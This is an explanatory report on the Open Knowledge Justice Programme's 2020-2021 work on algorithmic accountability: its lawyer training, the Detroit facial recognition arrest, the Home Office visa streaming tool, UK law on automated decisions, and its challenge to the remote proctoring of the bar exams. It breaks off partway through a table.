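# The Open Knowledge Justice Programme and Algorithmic Accountability

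## Why an open data organisation turned to algorithms and the law, 2019 to 2020

The Open Knowledge Justice Programme was a small project that taught lawyers to question decisions that involve algorithms. An algorithm is a set of steps that a computer follows to complete a task. The Open Knowledge Foundation (OKF), a non-profit founded in the UK in 2004, launched the programme in April 2020 and ran it through 2021. The programme also threatened one legal action, over the software that monitored trainee barristers during their exams in August 2020.

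OKF's founder, Rufus Pollock, defined information as "open" when everyone is free to use it, build on it and share it. OKF wants all non-personal information to be open, including public spending records and research data but not medical records. Its best-known product is CKAN, a software platform for publishing data, and its School of Data project taught people to work with data. Catherine Stihler became its chief executive in 2019 after twenty years in the European Parliament. In an interview that July, the Carnegie Council's *Working Toward an "Open Knowledge" Future, with Catherine Stihler* (2019), she pointed to the European Union's coming proposals on artificial intelligence (AI) and said she wanted such policies to be open and accountable.

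Algorithmic accountability means making those who deploy an algorithm explain it, justify it and answer for the harm it does. Suppose a council uses software to select benefit claims for fraud checks. An accountable council can say what the software is for and how often it is wrong, and it gives wrongly suspected claimants a way to complain.

Strategic litigation is one way to force such answers. The Digital Freedom Fund, which later paid for the programme's legal work, defines it in *Our Strategic Framework for 2026–2030* as legal cases designed to have an impact beyond the parties directly involved. Such a case is meant to produce a ruling that other people can rely on, or a change of policy, whereas an ordinary claimant may win compensation and leave the system running. The fund warns that strategic cases often take years and lose momentum without long-term support.

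### From consultation to launch

OKF announced its move into AI on 13 March 2020. It reasoned that algorithms raised the same questions of transparency and accountability as open data, and that its experience of building communities and teaching data skills would carry over (Open Knowledge Foundation, 2020). Its open data work was only partly a model for this, because an open data campaign can stop once the data is public, whereas someone harmed by an algorithm also needs a remedy, and usually a lawyer to obtain it.

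Two members of OKF's staff, Foulkes and Lombion, had already spent about six months consulting legal professionals across the UK. They reported the result in *Supporting legal professionals in the fight for algorithmic accountability* in April 2020, when they launched the programme. They wrote that algorithms were becoming part of legal practice while lawyers had few resources for dealing with them. They attributed this partly to the lack of a clear legal framework, but mainly to how quickly algorithms had spread, well ahead of public debate and policy. Lawyers, including judges, asked basic questions, such as what an algorithm is and how it differs from AI. They also asked practical ones, such as which laws govern algorithms in policing, benefits or banking, and what kind of expert can help investigate one. Foulkes and Lombion did not report how many people they had consulted or how they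 had chosen them, so the finding is best read as the impression of two well-placed people.

Meg Foulkes designed and directed the programme. She had worked at OKF since 2012, after advising asylum seekers detained at the Oakington immigration removal centre. According to the programme's page of April 2021, she was studying to become a barrister alongside her job, which gave her a personal view of the exams that the programme later challenged. Cédric Lombion, a political science graduate based in Bordeaux, had joined OKF in 2015. He led the School of Data and had trained journalists and others to work with data. Foulkes had also worked on School of Data projects, and she built the programme's curriculum from that experience.

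Their launch plan was a grid. The rows were three aims: accountability (challenging harmful algorithms), monitoring (finding out what algorithms do in practice) and improvement (getting organisations to use them better). The columns were the three things that OKF believed had made the open data movement work: shared definitions, standard resources and literacy. For shared definitions, Foulkes and Lombion planned to build a global community of legal professionals and civic organisations with a common understanding of the issues. The table gives an example of the other activities they planned.

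| Aim | Standard resources | Literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Take part in shaping the EU's AI policy | Write open guides to analysing algorithms for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully |
| Monitoring | Map the relevant legislation, case law and ethics guidelines | Train legal professionals to investigate an algorithm's effects |
| Improvement | Collect and improve checklists for assessing algorithms, such as the EU's | Train lawyers in public administration on algorithmic risk |

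The April plan was narrower than the March commitment. In March, OKF had talked of training journalists as well as lawyers, and of mapping where governments used algorithms. The April plan provided training only for lawyers, and its map was to show the law. The plan did not include any court cases brought by the programme itself. OKF's *Annual Report* for 2020 described strategic litigation as "brand new" for the organisation, made possible that December by a grant from the Digital Freedom Fund.

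### What counts as a public impact algorithm

Most algorithms are of no interest to a campaigning lawyer, so the programme coined a term for those that are. As the Open Knowledge Foundation set it out in early 2021, a public impact algorithm has four features:

1. it involves automated decision-making;
2. it uses AI and algorithms;
3. a government or a company deploys it;
4. it has the potential to cause serious negative impacts on individuals and communities.

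The programme explained on its page that a decision may have a serious impact because it concerns a fundamental right, such as a person's liberty, safety or welfare entitlements.

In an explanation published on 4 February 2021, Foulkes contrasted two cases, one of which was a streaming service that makes a harmless mistake by recommending music somebody dislikes. The service is a company, it uses an algorithm, and no person picks the songs, so the example meets the first three conditions. It fails only the fourth, so the definition depends almost entirely on what counts as "serious".

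Her other case was Robert Williams, a Black man from a suburb of Detroit whom police arrested for a theft he had not committed. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented him, and its *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes his arrest as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow from a false facial recognition match. His lawyers' pleading, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), sets out the steps that led to it. In October 2018 a thief took five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Five months later a detective sent a blurry still from the shop's security footage for a facial recognition search. The Michigan State Police returned a possible match, the photo on Williams's expired driving licence. Their report carried a warning in capitals that this was only an investigative lead and not probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest.

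A second detective then showed a security contractor six photos, including Williams's current licence photo. She had not been in the shop, but she had watched the same footage, and police had told her that facial recognition had already produced a match. She picked Williams. The detective wrote his warrant request the same day and did not mention that she was not an eyewitness. A prosecutor approved the request and a magistrate issued the warrant. On 9 January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors dismissed the charge on 23 January.

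Foulkes wrongly dated the arrest to June 2020 and wrote that the police's admission came when the matter reached trial, but there was no trial. Williams sued in April 2021 and settled on 28 June 2024. Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, White reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (Associated Press, 2024). Its police must now back up any facial recognition result with independent and reliable evidence before making an arrest. They must also train officers in the technology's dangers and, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, review cases from 2017 to 2023 in which they used it. Williams's lawyers still call any police use of the technology "deeply problematic" in the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024).

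The case clearly meets three of the four conditions. A police force deployed the software, the software was a form of AI, and a man lost his liberty. It is harder to say whether there was "automated decision-making". The software produced a name, which a detective, a contractor, a prosecutor and a magistrate each then had a chance to reject. Foulkes wrote that police had charged Williams "solely" on the output of an algorithm, which would meet the fourth condition, but the warrant request also relied on the photo line-up.

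The programme's leading example meets the first condition only if that condition covers software that informs a person's decision, as well as software whose output takes effect without human judgement. But this broader reading would also include a great deal of ordinary office software, provided the stakes are high enough. A sensible test might be whether the people involved had independent grounds for rejecting the software's output, but the programme's definition contains no such test. In Detroit they had almost none, since the contractor was looking at the same poor images that had caused the software's error. It is also unclear whether the condition covers another of Foulkes's examples, the remote proctoring software that supervises exams taken at home. This software may flag a disabled student's repetitive movements as suspicious, but the flag is only advice until somebody acts on it.

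Lombion had used a looser definition in late 2020, which covered any algorithm whose context of use gave it the potential to harm people "due to technical and/or non-technical issues" in its implementation. Williams's arrest fits this definition easily, because careless detective work is a non-technical issue. The four-part version is easier to teach and specifies who is responsible, but it fits cases like his less easily.

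It is also unclear whether the two conditions cover conventional simulations. The Open Knowledge Foundation first announced its plans in a forum post, *Open knowledge, AI and algorithms* (2020). A reader who worked on energy systems replied that conventional simulations raise the same issues as AI, referring to the models that economists, climate researchers and epidemiologists use, whose results even an attentive reader could not guess from the inputs. The word "algorithms" in the second condition is broad enough to include these models. The first condition seems to exclude them, because a model of an epidemic informs ministers but decides nothing about a particular person, however serious its consequences may be.

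### Trust in the tool or in the people around it

Lombion gave his looser definition in an essay on the Open Knowledge Foundation's blog that argued against the phrase "trustworthy AI". The phrase came from an expert group appointed by the European Commission. In the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and added seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability.

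Lombion called the requirements "sound and comprehensive" but objected to putting them under one label. Technical robustness is a property of the software, while most of the other requirements depend on regulators, operators and complaints procedures, which take years to build. He argued that a label attached to the product draws attention to the product and away from the institutions.

Lombion compared AI with aviation, where passengers trust pilot training, the oversight of aircraft design and legal safety standards, and nobody calls the plane itself trustworthy. Aviation authorities elsewhere generally accepted planes certified by their American counterpart because they trusted its oversight. They lost that trust after the scandal over Boeing's 737 MAX, and authorities around the world asked to certify the plane themselves. Lombion feared that a "trustworthy" label on AI would work like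 the organic sticker on fruit. An official could buy a labelled system without asking whether it suited the task or whether anyone should use such a system at all, and the people subject to it would have no say.

The aviation comparison only partly supports Lombion's case, because aviation also certifies the aircraft, and "airworthy", a term he mentions in a footnote, is a label on a tool. That label works because it has a precise meaning and an authority can ground the plane. His case is therefore strongest against a vague label that nobody enforces. The Commission's guidelines were open to that criticism, since the checklist that followed in July 2020 was for self-assessment. But the guidelines also called for audits and for redress when things go wrong, and the programme's own launch plan had included work on improving the EU checklist.

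The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had sat on the expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* because, he argued, only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject. Lombion's argument does not depend on this premise. Even if it makes sense to trust a machine, somebody has to answer for it when it fails. In Detroit, the failures that mattered most were by the police, who had no policy on facial recognition when they ran the search.

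### How much openness the programme asked for

When OKF announced its litigation work in early 2021, it complained that governments could buy software without being transparent about the system's objectives, its accuracy and an assessment of the risk that it would cause harm. OKF wrote that it was "not expecting all algorithms to be open" and doubted that this would even be useful, although its mission might suggest a demand that all such software be public, since source code is non-personal information.

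Lombion had gone further a few months earlier. In his essay he wrote that algorithms in public services "should be open source", meaning that anyone may inspect and reuse the code. Where intellectual property law prevented this, he wanted compulsory audits instead, in which regulators would see the code and outside auditors would monitor key indicators through a technical connection to the system. By April 2021 the programme was describing its latest advocacy as a push for "open access to the mechanics" of these technologies so that experts could audit them properly. This went beyond the three disclosures but stopped short of publishing everything. The programme never quite settled on one demand, though the early 2021 announcement is its most careful statement.

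Vendors replied that their code was a trade secret. This objection is partly reasonable, because a company that has paid to develop a product loses its advantage if rivals can copy it, and OKF's own mission includes fair reward for creators and innovators. But it barely applies to the three disclosures, because a police force can publish what a system is for, what risks it has assessed and how often the system errs without revealing the code. Such disclosures might have helped Williams more than the code would have. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, later said that facial recognition alone would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time, and the magistrate who signed the warrant had seen neither an error rate nor the software's confidence score for the match.

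The trade secret argument is a bigger problem for the programme's other complaint, that outside experts could not work out why and how an algorithm was causing harm. An accuracy figure can show that a system fails more often for Black people than for white people. To find the cause, an expert may need the code, the training data or at least the chance to run tests, which vendors are most anxious to protect. Lombion's audits would have addressed this by letting regulators inspect systems in confidence. The three disclosures alone would not have done so. OKF also framed them as a duty on governments, so they did not cover private companies, even though its definition of a public impact algorithm did.

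## Training lawyers to question automated decisions, 2020 to 2021

OKF was teaching lawyers about algorithms before it named the programme. On 26 February 2020 it gave a two-hour breakfast seminar at a barristers' chambers in London. The agenda in 5 Essex Chambers' *Public Law Algorithms* (2020) covered definitions, the laws that regulate automated decisions, and how software gets from a laboratory or company into a public service. The last item was "challenging and defending" such decisions, and OKF aimed the seminar at decision-makers as well as lawyers.

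A free 90-minute webinar on 30 April 2020 followed the launch. Open Knowledge Foundation's *Announcing the launch of the Open Knowledge Justice Programme* (2020) advertised an introduction to automated decision systems and a method that lawyers could use to investigate them. OKF put a recording on YouTube, but no written account of the method's steps appears to survive.

Foulkes and Lombion wanted to reach barristers, solicitors, judges and campaigners, as well as lawyers inside public administration. By April 2021 the Open Knowledge Justice Programme was offering sessions lasting from 90 minutes to two days. One course, "AI for Public Lawyers", taught the basics of working with data and then applied them to judicial review. It required no coding, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation.

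The best documented session is an online workshop on immigration and automation, announced by the Open Knowledge Foundation (2021) in July 2021 and scheduled for 19 August. Foulkes and Lombion planned to cover how algorithms work, where immigration systems use them or soon might, the harm they can do to individuals and society, and legal strategies for challenging them. Participants would then work in groups on "a realistic case study", whose subject OKF did not announce. They would also receive a guide with answers to their questions. The workshop lasted 90 minutes and had 20 places at £110 each, with two reduced to £27.50 for people without a wage. Selling every place would have raised about £2,000, so workshops like this could not have supported the programme for long.

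Free monthly meetups began on 9 September 2021. The Open Knowledge Foundation (2021) invited lawyers who wanted to spot algorithms that affected their clients and officials who wanted to deploy algorithms fairly. For the second, on 14 October, the Open Knowledge Foundation (2021) advertised a talk by one of its developers, Patricio del Boca, on the harm automated decisions can cause and the ethics of a developer's work. The programme also held monthly data law workshops that drew on its exam challenge, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *Intrusive and discriminatory impacts of remote proctoring in the UK*, which does not give their dates or number.

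There is almost no evidence of what the training achieved. In early 2021 the Open Knowledge Foundation mentioned "great feedback from our first trainees" but did not say how many there had been or what they had found useful. The Digital Freedom Fund reported that the programme had found its legal arguments, which rested on data and equality rights, transferable to other areas of law, but this was the trainers' view of their own material. No attendance figures, survey results or cases brought by former trainees have come to light. By contrast, the University of Oxford's *The Oxford LawTech Education Programme Pilots First Modules* (2020) reported almost 500 participants in that programme's first two online modules, which taught lawyers about computer science. Attendance figures for the Open Knowledge training would show how many people it reached, though not whether they learned anything.

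### The partners

In April 2021 the programme named ten organisations it had worked with. They included 5 Essex, which hosted the February seminar; the Digital Freedom Fund, which paid for the legal challenge; and the Privacy Collective, a campaign group that published an interview with Foulkes.

The Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law planned a two-day course with OKF, probably for June 2020. *Legal Practice in the Digital Age*, from BIICL, the centre's parent institute, set out an ambitious syllabus. Lawyers would learn to judge statistical evidence, handle location and social media data, build databases and evaluate an algorithm's behaviour. BIICL postponed the course, and there is no sign that it took place later. It is the only two-day course whose syllabus survives, so the longest sessions the programme advertised may never have run.

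The most surprising names on the list are Police Scotland and the Scottish Police Authority, the public body that oversees it. No public record of what OKF did for either appears to survive. The two police bodies held a joint webinar on AI in policing on 26 February 2021, but the programme in Scottish Police Authority's *Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2021) lists no speaker from OKF. The Scottish Police Authority later reported that more than 80 people took part, including some from civil society organisations it did not name. Scottish Police Authority's *Data Ethics Governance Framework* (2022) credits academics and civil society with helping to develop it. OKF may have contributed to the webinar or the framework, or may only have trained some staff. The partnership fits OKF's statement that it also worked with organisations deploying algorithms, to help them reduce the risks.

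There also appears to be no record of training with the law firm Deighton Pierce Glynn, the barristers' chambers Garden Court, or the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. The tenth partner, the Public Law Project, ran its own courses.

### The Public Law Project's courses

The Public Law Project, a legal charity that helps people challenge decisions by public bodies, was teaching this subject before the programme existed. Binns (2019) gave a talk, *Explaining algorithms and automation*, at the charity's annual conference in October 2019, six months before the programme's launch. The slides (Public Law Project, 2019) distinguish between putting a paper form online, automating a payment, and using software to make or support a decision, such as whether someone is eligible for a benefit.

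In November 2020 the charity ran a three-day course, and Lombion gave the opening talk with Reuben Binns, an Oxford academic, so the two organisations collaborated as much as they competed. Participants in the charity's next workshop, described in Public Law Project's *Rise of the robots*, had to watch a video with the same title as that talk. If the video was a recording of the talk, Lombion's teaching reached a second group of lawyers through the charity.

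| | The programme, August 2021 | Public Law Project, November 2020 | Public Law Project, July 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live teaching | 90 minutes | About nine hours over three days | Three hours, after videos, reading and a quiz |
| Full price | £110 including VAT | £100 plus VAT | £75 |
| Teachers | Foulkes and Lombion | Academics, barristers and campaigners | Barristers, a solicitor and the charity's staff |
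| Exercise | One case study | One hypothetical case | Two hypothetical cases, on A-level results and sham marriages |

Like the Public Law Project, a charity, the programme explained the technology, went through the law and finished with a group exercise. The charity offered far more teaching for the money, and some of its teachers had fought the leading cases themselves. It brought in speakers from the challenges to police facial recognition in Wales and to a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud.

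The programme's background in data and its wider audience set it apart. The planned Bingham Centre course treated statistics and databases as skills that lawyers should have themselves, whereas the charity concentrated on grounds of challenge. The programme also invited people who deployed algorithms, while the charity designed its courses for lawyers challenging the government. There is a good argument for teaching both sides, since an official who understands the risks may prevent harm that a court could only remedy. But a programme that trains an organisation may find it harder to criticise that organisation in public, and OKF did not explain how it would handle that conflict.

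### Six questions about a visa algorithm

Chai Patel of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI) also spoke on the November course. The charity had recently challenged the Home Office's "streaming tool" for visa applications. The case illustrates the questions that such training teaches lawyers to ask, although there is no evidence that the programme used it in its own immigration workshop.

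A lawyer would first ask what the system decides. Officially, the streaming tool rated applications red, amber or green only to decide how closely an official should examine them. To approve a red application, an official had to justify the decision to a more senior officer. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), about 99.5 percent of green applications succeeded but only 48.59 percent of red ones. JCWI and Foxglove, a technology campaign non-profit that worked with it on the case, argued that a red rating made officials look for reasons to refuse. They also cited a 2017 report in which the chief inspector of borders called the tool a "de facto decision-making tool".

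A tool that accurately picked out weak applications would also produce a gap in success rates, so the gap does not prove their point. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare similar applications with different ratings, or ask officials to decide without seeing the rating.

A lawyer would next need to ask who runs the system. Here it was a government department, so JCWI could seek judicial review, and anyone could request documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Neither route is normally available against a private company. A lawyer would also need to check that the system had handled the client's application. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* described a tool that had for years processed every visa application. But according to Trendall (2020), in *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*, the government's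 lawyers wrote that the Home Office had recently limited it to visit visas and a few other routes. Each description could be true of a different period, since the tool dated from at least 2015.

The Home Office never disclosed how the tool weighed its factors, but it admitted that nationality was one of them. It kept a list of suspect nationalities, and an applicant with one of these automatically received a red rating. A nationality could be added to the list by accumulating "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as overstays. If 1,000 people of a listed nationality were all rated red, and 1,000 people of an unlisted one made equally good applications and were all rated green, officials would refuse about 514 people in the first group and 5 in the second, assuming the rating alone causes the gap in success rates between red and green applications. The 514 refusals would then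 count as grounds for keeping the first nationality on the list.

The UK Human Rights Blog compared this loop to reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts itself according to the results of its own actions. Even without software that learns, officials who updated a simple list from the refusal figures would produce the same effect, so a lawyer should still pursue the point when told that a system "isn't AI".

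The fourth question is which law applies. JCWI relied mainly on the Equality Act 2010, which treats discrimination by nationality as a form of race discrimination. The Home Office had a partial defence, because a minister may authorise closer examination of applicants of particular nationalities. The dispute was therefore about whether the tool had gone beyond examination and influenced the result. JCWI also argued that the feedback loop was irrational, a separate ground of judicial review, and Foxglove argued that the Home Office had not carried out the required data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

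In *Automated state decision-making*, Leslie recommends that lawyers ask for a system's DPIA and equality impact assessment, which public bodies generally do not have to publish. A client can also make a subject access request, which requires an organisation to hand over the personal data it holds about them. The request can ask whether software informed the decision. However, a public body may refuse to release documents or heavily redact them, for instance to protect law enforcement, and a subject access request reveals only one person's case. For the streaming tool, a lawyer would also want the nationality list, the minister's authorisation and the success rates by nationality and rating.

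Finally, lawyers have to decide which expert to ask. In this case, a statistician would have been more useful at first than the more obvious choice, a software engineer, because the main factual dispute was whether ratings changed decisions. An engineer would have become important once the Home Office disclosed the tool's design.

On 3 August 2020 the government's lawyers wrote that the Home Office would suspend the tool from 7 August and redesign the process by the end of October. In the meantime it would sort applications without using nationality. The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory and said that the pandemic had reduced the number of applications, making this a convenient time for a redesign. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) reports that it also promised to carry out and disclose impact assessments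 for any new system, and calls the claim the first known successful challenge to an algorithmic decision-making system. Because the Home Office agreed to suspend the tool before a hearing, no court ruled on the arguments and the case set no precedent.

### The law on automated decisions since 2020

JCWI's main arguments did not depend on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which in 2020 was the one rule written specifically for automated decisions. The GDPR is an EU law, and the UK kept its own version after Brexit. Article 22 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects. It had exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, but even then people could usually ask for a human to reconsider.

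Article 22's weak point was that it covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An official decided every visa application, so the Home Office could say that the article did not apply. A lawyer could reply that an official who merely approves the software's output is not meaningfully involved. But Leslie points out that lawyers often cannot get enough information about how officials use a system to show this.

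The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. They cover significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. This makes the test clearer, but the Act also relaxes the general restriction. An organisation may now make most such decisions by software alone if it tells the people affected and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain where a decision uses especially sensitive data, which includes health and ethnic origin but not nationality itself.

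Overall, the Act makes fully automated decisions easier to introduce and gives lawyers fewer grounds for arguing that software should not have made a decision at all. It would have made little difference to JCWI's claim, because the Equality Act and the ordinary grounds of judicial review still apply whether or not an official takes the final decision.

The government has also made some information easier to find. In November 2021 it first published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template on which public bodies describe a tool's purpose, data, risks and role in decisions. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, so it can cover a system like the streaming tool even when an official is involved. The government made the standard mandatory for central government departments in February 2024 and later extended it to some other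 national bodies, but not to police forces or local councils. The requirement is government policy rather than statute and allows exemptions, for example for national security.

The template asks for much of what OKF wanted governments to disclose in early 2021, but outside investigation is still needed. The Public Law Project keeps its own register of government algorithms, which listed 55 tools in 2025, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Public law litigation in the automated state*. The foundation is now funding two of the charity's researchers to study what information lawyers need to challenge such systems and at what stage they need it. The researchers will use their findings to produce training materials.

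## The legal challenge to remotely supervised bar exams, 2020 to early 2021

Barristers are lawyers who specialise in arguing cases in court. In 2020, trainee barristers in England and Wales took the Bar Professional Training Course. The Bar Standards Board (BSB), which regulates barristers, set and marked three of the course's exams: professional ethics, civil litigation and criminal litigation. It cancelled the April sitting because of the first pandemic lockdown. The BSB then announced that students could take the exams at home in August, with the US testing company Pearson VUE supervising them remotely (Bar Standards Board, 2020). About 2,200 students were due to sit them, according to the BSB's *Response to Bar Proposal* (2020). Foulkes, the programme's director, was one of these students.

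### How the exams worked

According to the Bar Standards Board's *Candidates’ Guide to Pearson VUE Exams* (2020), candidates accepted Pearson VUE's privacy statement and a policy on facial comparison by AI when booking. On exam day, they photographed their head and shoulders, their photo ID and four views of the room. Software compared the face with the ID, and a Pearson VUE employee checked the room. If the automated check failed, an employee compared the candidate with the ID by eye.

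An invigilator, or proctor, then watched the candidate through the webcam throughout the exam. The ethics paper lasted two hours and 45 minutes and the others three hours. Candidates could not use pen and paper or leave the room, even to go to the toilet. Only a human could end an exam early. OKF later wrote that candidates had gone up to five hours without a toilet break. This may be true of a few candidates, because those entitled to extra time could sit the exams at home, but the standard papers were much shorter.

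Candidates could also ask to sit at a Pearson VUE test centre, where they could take breaks. Those who needed adjustments, for example because of a disability, had priority, and others could not book a centre until 20 July. Anyone could postpone until December without losing one of their permitted attempts.

Pearson VUE's early figures were far too high. In the first week it reported that 97% of candidates had completed their exam. By September the Bar Standards Board (BSB) was saying that difficulties had affected around one third of exams, according to Legal Futures' *BSB*. The BSB (2021) later put the proportion of exams completed at around 75%. The Stack's *Warnings over remote proctoring data protection, DPIA need, after trainee barristers' exam* reported that nearly 30% of students could not finish, and the Open Knowledge Foundation wrote that one third could not. It may have confused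 exams affected by difficulties with exams left incomplete.

The BSB's figure is for exams and the other two are for people, so the share of students who failed to finish at least one exam could have been well above a quarter. If every student had booked all three papers, a quarter of the exams would have gone unfinished whether 25% of students finished none or 75% finished all but one.

### From student complaints to a legal letter

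In June 2020, before OKF objected, a group called Students Against the BSB Exam Regulations wrote to the BSB, arguing that the format was unfair to disabled people, women and carers. In July, barristers in a trade union offered to support students who sued the BSB, according to Legal Futures' *Union offers to back students who want to sue BSB*.

Foulkes made her own case in *The Guardian* that month. Hussain reported in *BPTC student raises bias and privacy concerns over exam proctoring* that she called exam integrity a "laudable" aim but argued that the system suited a white candidate with no disability, a fast connection and no dependants at home. She later told The Stack that she had refused to consent to the collection of her biometric data, in this case measurements of her face. Being a candidate gave her direct knowledge of the system but also a personal stake in the dispute. When OKF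 announced the challenge, it cited "student reports" without mentioning that its director was a student on the course, although the programme's own page mentioned her studies.

OKF wrote to the BSB on 9 October 2020. The letter does not appear to be public, but OKF set out its case again in *Management of the August Sittings of the Centralised Examinations*, its submission to the independent review of the exams. OKF argued that two early decisions by the BSB, to keep the exams closed-book and to use Pearson VUE's remote system, had determined most of what followed. The dates of the BSB's risk assessments, including its equality impact assessments (EIAs), were therefore central to OKF's case. In an EIA, a public body records how a decision may affect groups protected by equality law.

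| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 April 2020 | The BSB carries out its first EIA |
| 7 May | The BSB announces its decision, according to OKF; the BSB's public notice is dated 13 May |
| 9 June | The BSB revises the EIA |
| 11 to 21 August | Students sit the exams |
| 9 October | OKF writes to the BSB |
| 15 January 2021 | OKF sends its submission to the review |

### The data protection impact assessment

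Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, particularly with new technology. The duty falls on the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data. OKF argued that the BSB was the controller and that face matching and surveillance in people's homes were plainly high-risk.

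The BSB told OKF that it had decided to contract with Pearson VUE before completing the DPIA, which it had worked on while finalising the arrangements. OKF replied that a DPIA must come early enough to change the decision, because afterwards it can only record risks already accepted. It argued that an earlier DPIA would have made the BSB consider the accuracy of face matching, the intrusion into candidates' homes and the defects in Pearson VUE's privacy policy.

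This is a good argument about the purpose of a DPIA, but it does not by itself prove a breach. Article 35 requires the DPIA before processing starts, which can be after the parties sign a contract. If the BSB finished the DPIA before candidates began booking, it could have met the deadline. OKF acknowledged that it did not know when the BSB had finished the DPIA or what it covered. It still wrote that the BSB had not considered biometrics "at all", which it could not have known without seeing the document.

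OKF also relied on the Court of Appeal's 2020 decision in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. Police had used live facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist. They scanned Ed Bridges while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest, according to the New Law Journal (2020). The court ruled that this use was unlawful and that the police's DPIA had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights.

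*Bridges* shows that judges will examine the quality of a DPIA, but it gives less support to OKF's argument about timing, because the police had produced a DPIA and the court criticised its contents. As Gowling WLG noted, the claim concerned section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the law enforcement equivalent of Article 35. The court also ruled on 11 August, the first day of the exams, so the BSB could not have consulted the judgment that spring.

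The BSB's main defence was urgency. Hanmer (2020), its director of regulatory operations, wrote that the alternative to computer-based exams was to postpone them indefinitely, and that August was the earliest possible date. The BSB's chair later said that such a change would normally take at least 12 months to plan and pilot. Urgency explains why the BSB could not run a long consultation or trial, but it is a weaker excuse for choosing a supplier before finishing the DPIA, since Article 35 makes no exception for emergencies and even a short assessment could have identified the main risks.

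### The equality assessments

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. Courts have held that public bodies must do this before and while they make a decision.

According to OKF, the BSB's first EIA treated a remote exam as equivalent to one in an exam hall, so it concentrated on the estimated 12% of students who needed adjustments for paper exams. The BSB concluded that the new format affected no protected characteristic except disability and that test centres would have enough places. Both conclusions were doubtful at best. For example, a student whose religion made her unwilling to let an unknown man watch her at home faced a problem that did not exist in an exam hall.

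The Bar Standards Board identified more effects in June but decided to proceed, partly because it was already effectively committed. According to the Open Knowledge Foundation, the revised equality impact assessment still did not consider whether face matching worked equally well for everyone, whether women would have to remove religious dress, or whether men would be watching women in their homes.

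*Bridges* helps OKF more on the equality duty than on the DPIA. Goudie (2020) explained in *PSED* that the duty concerns the process of making a decision, and that a public body must consider whether a policy that looks neutral may affect some groups more than others. Goulding (2021), a lawyer at Liberty, which represented Bridges, added in *Bridges v South Wales Police* that public bodies cannot use a lack of evidence as an excuse. The police had not tested their software properly, and its manufacturer had not given them the information they needed. OKF therefore had to show that the BSB had not made proper enquiries, rather than prove that Pearson VUE's software had discriminated against anyone.

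The BSB replied that it had taken "great care" over its equality duties, that humans were involved throughout and that Pearson VUE delivered more than 16 million exams a year. It had chosen the company because their established relationship allowed it to move quickly. But the 16 million figure covered all of Pearson VUE's exams, including those in test centres. The BSB's experience with the company came mainly from an aptitude test for the course, which it had introduced in 2013 after two pilots and a consultation. Candidates took that test in centres, where staff checked their identity in person. This record was a reason to trust Pearson VUE to deliver an exam, but it was little evidence of the risks of watching candidates at home.

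### Whether candidates could refuse

After logging in to the exam software, candidates had to tick boxes agreeing to video and audio recording and to the transfer of their data to the United States before they could continue. They also had to accept that they had "no right to privacy" where they were sitting and waive any privacy claims. OKF argued that candidates could not freely consent, as the GDPR requires, because they needed the exam to enter their profession.

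The barrister Perry (2020) had made a similar argument in July in *Why online exams may breach data protection, equality and consumer law*. He thought consent was especially doubtful where students had no alternative to an online exam. The BSB did offer alternatives, so the argument depends on whether candidates could use them in practice. Many could not, because test centre places ran short and waiting until December could delay a pupillage, the practical training that follows the course. OKF's argument is therefore strongest for candidates who tried to book a test centre and failed.

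The GDPR also allows organisations to process data without consent for tasks in the public interest, with stricter conditions for biometric data. If the BSB had met those conditions, the tick boxes would have been misleading, but invalid consent would not have made the processing unlawful.

OKF wrote that candidates received these requests moments before the exam and without warning. Foulkes told The Stack that she had less than 60 seconds. The boxes did appear at login, but the BSB had already told candidates about the facial comparison policy in its guide, and Perry had quoted some of the login wording five weeks before the first exam. Candidates therefore had some warning, though perhaps not of every term. OKF also quoted the GDPR as requiring that consent be "not imposed as a condition of operation". Those words are not in the regulation, although Article 7 addresses a similar concern.

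### Retention, reuse and transfers

Pearson VUE's standard privacy policy conflicted with what the BSB told candidates and, later, OKF.

| Issue | Pearson VUE's policy | The BSB's position |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Keep data as long as needed to provide services, and as the exam body instructs | Its shorter periods took priority: for UK and EU candidates, Pearson VUE would delete ID documents immediately, video within 24 hours and photos within 30 days |
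| Reuse | May use ID images to improve its own software | Pearson VUE did not apply this term to these exams |
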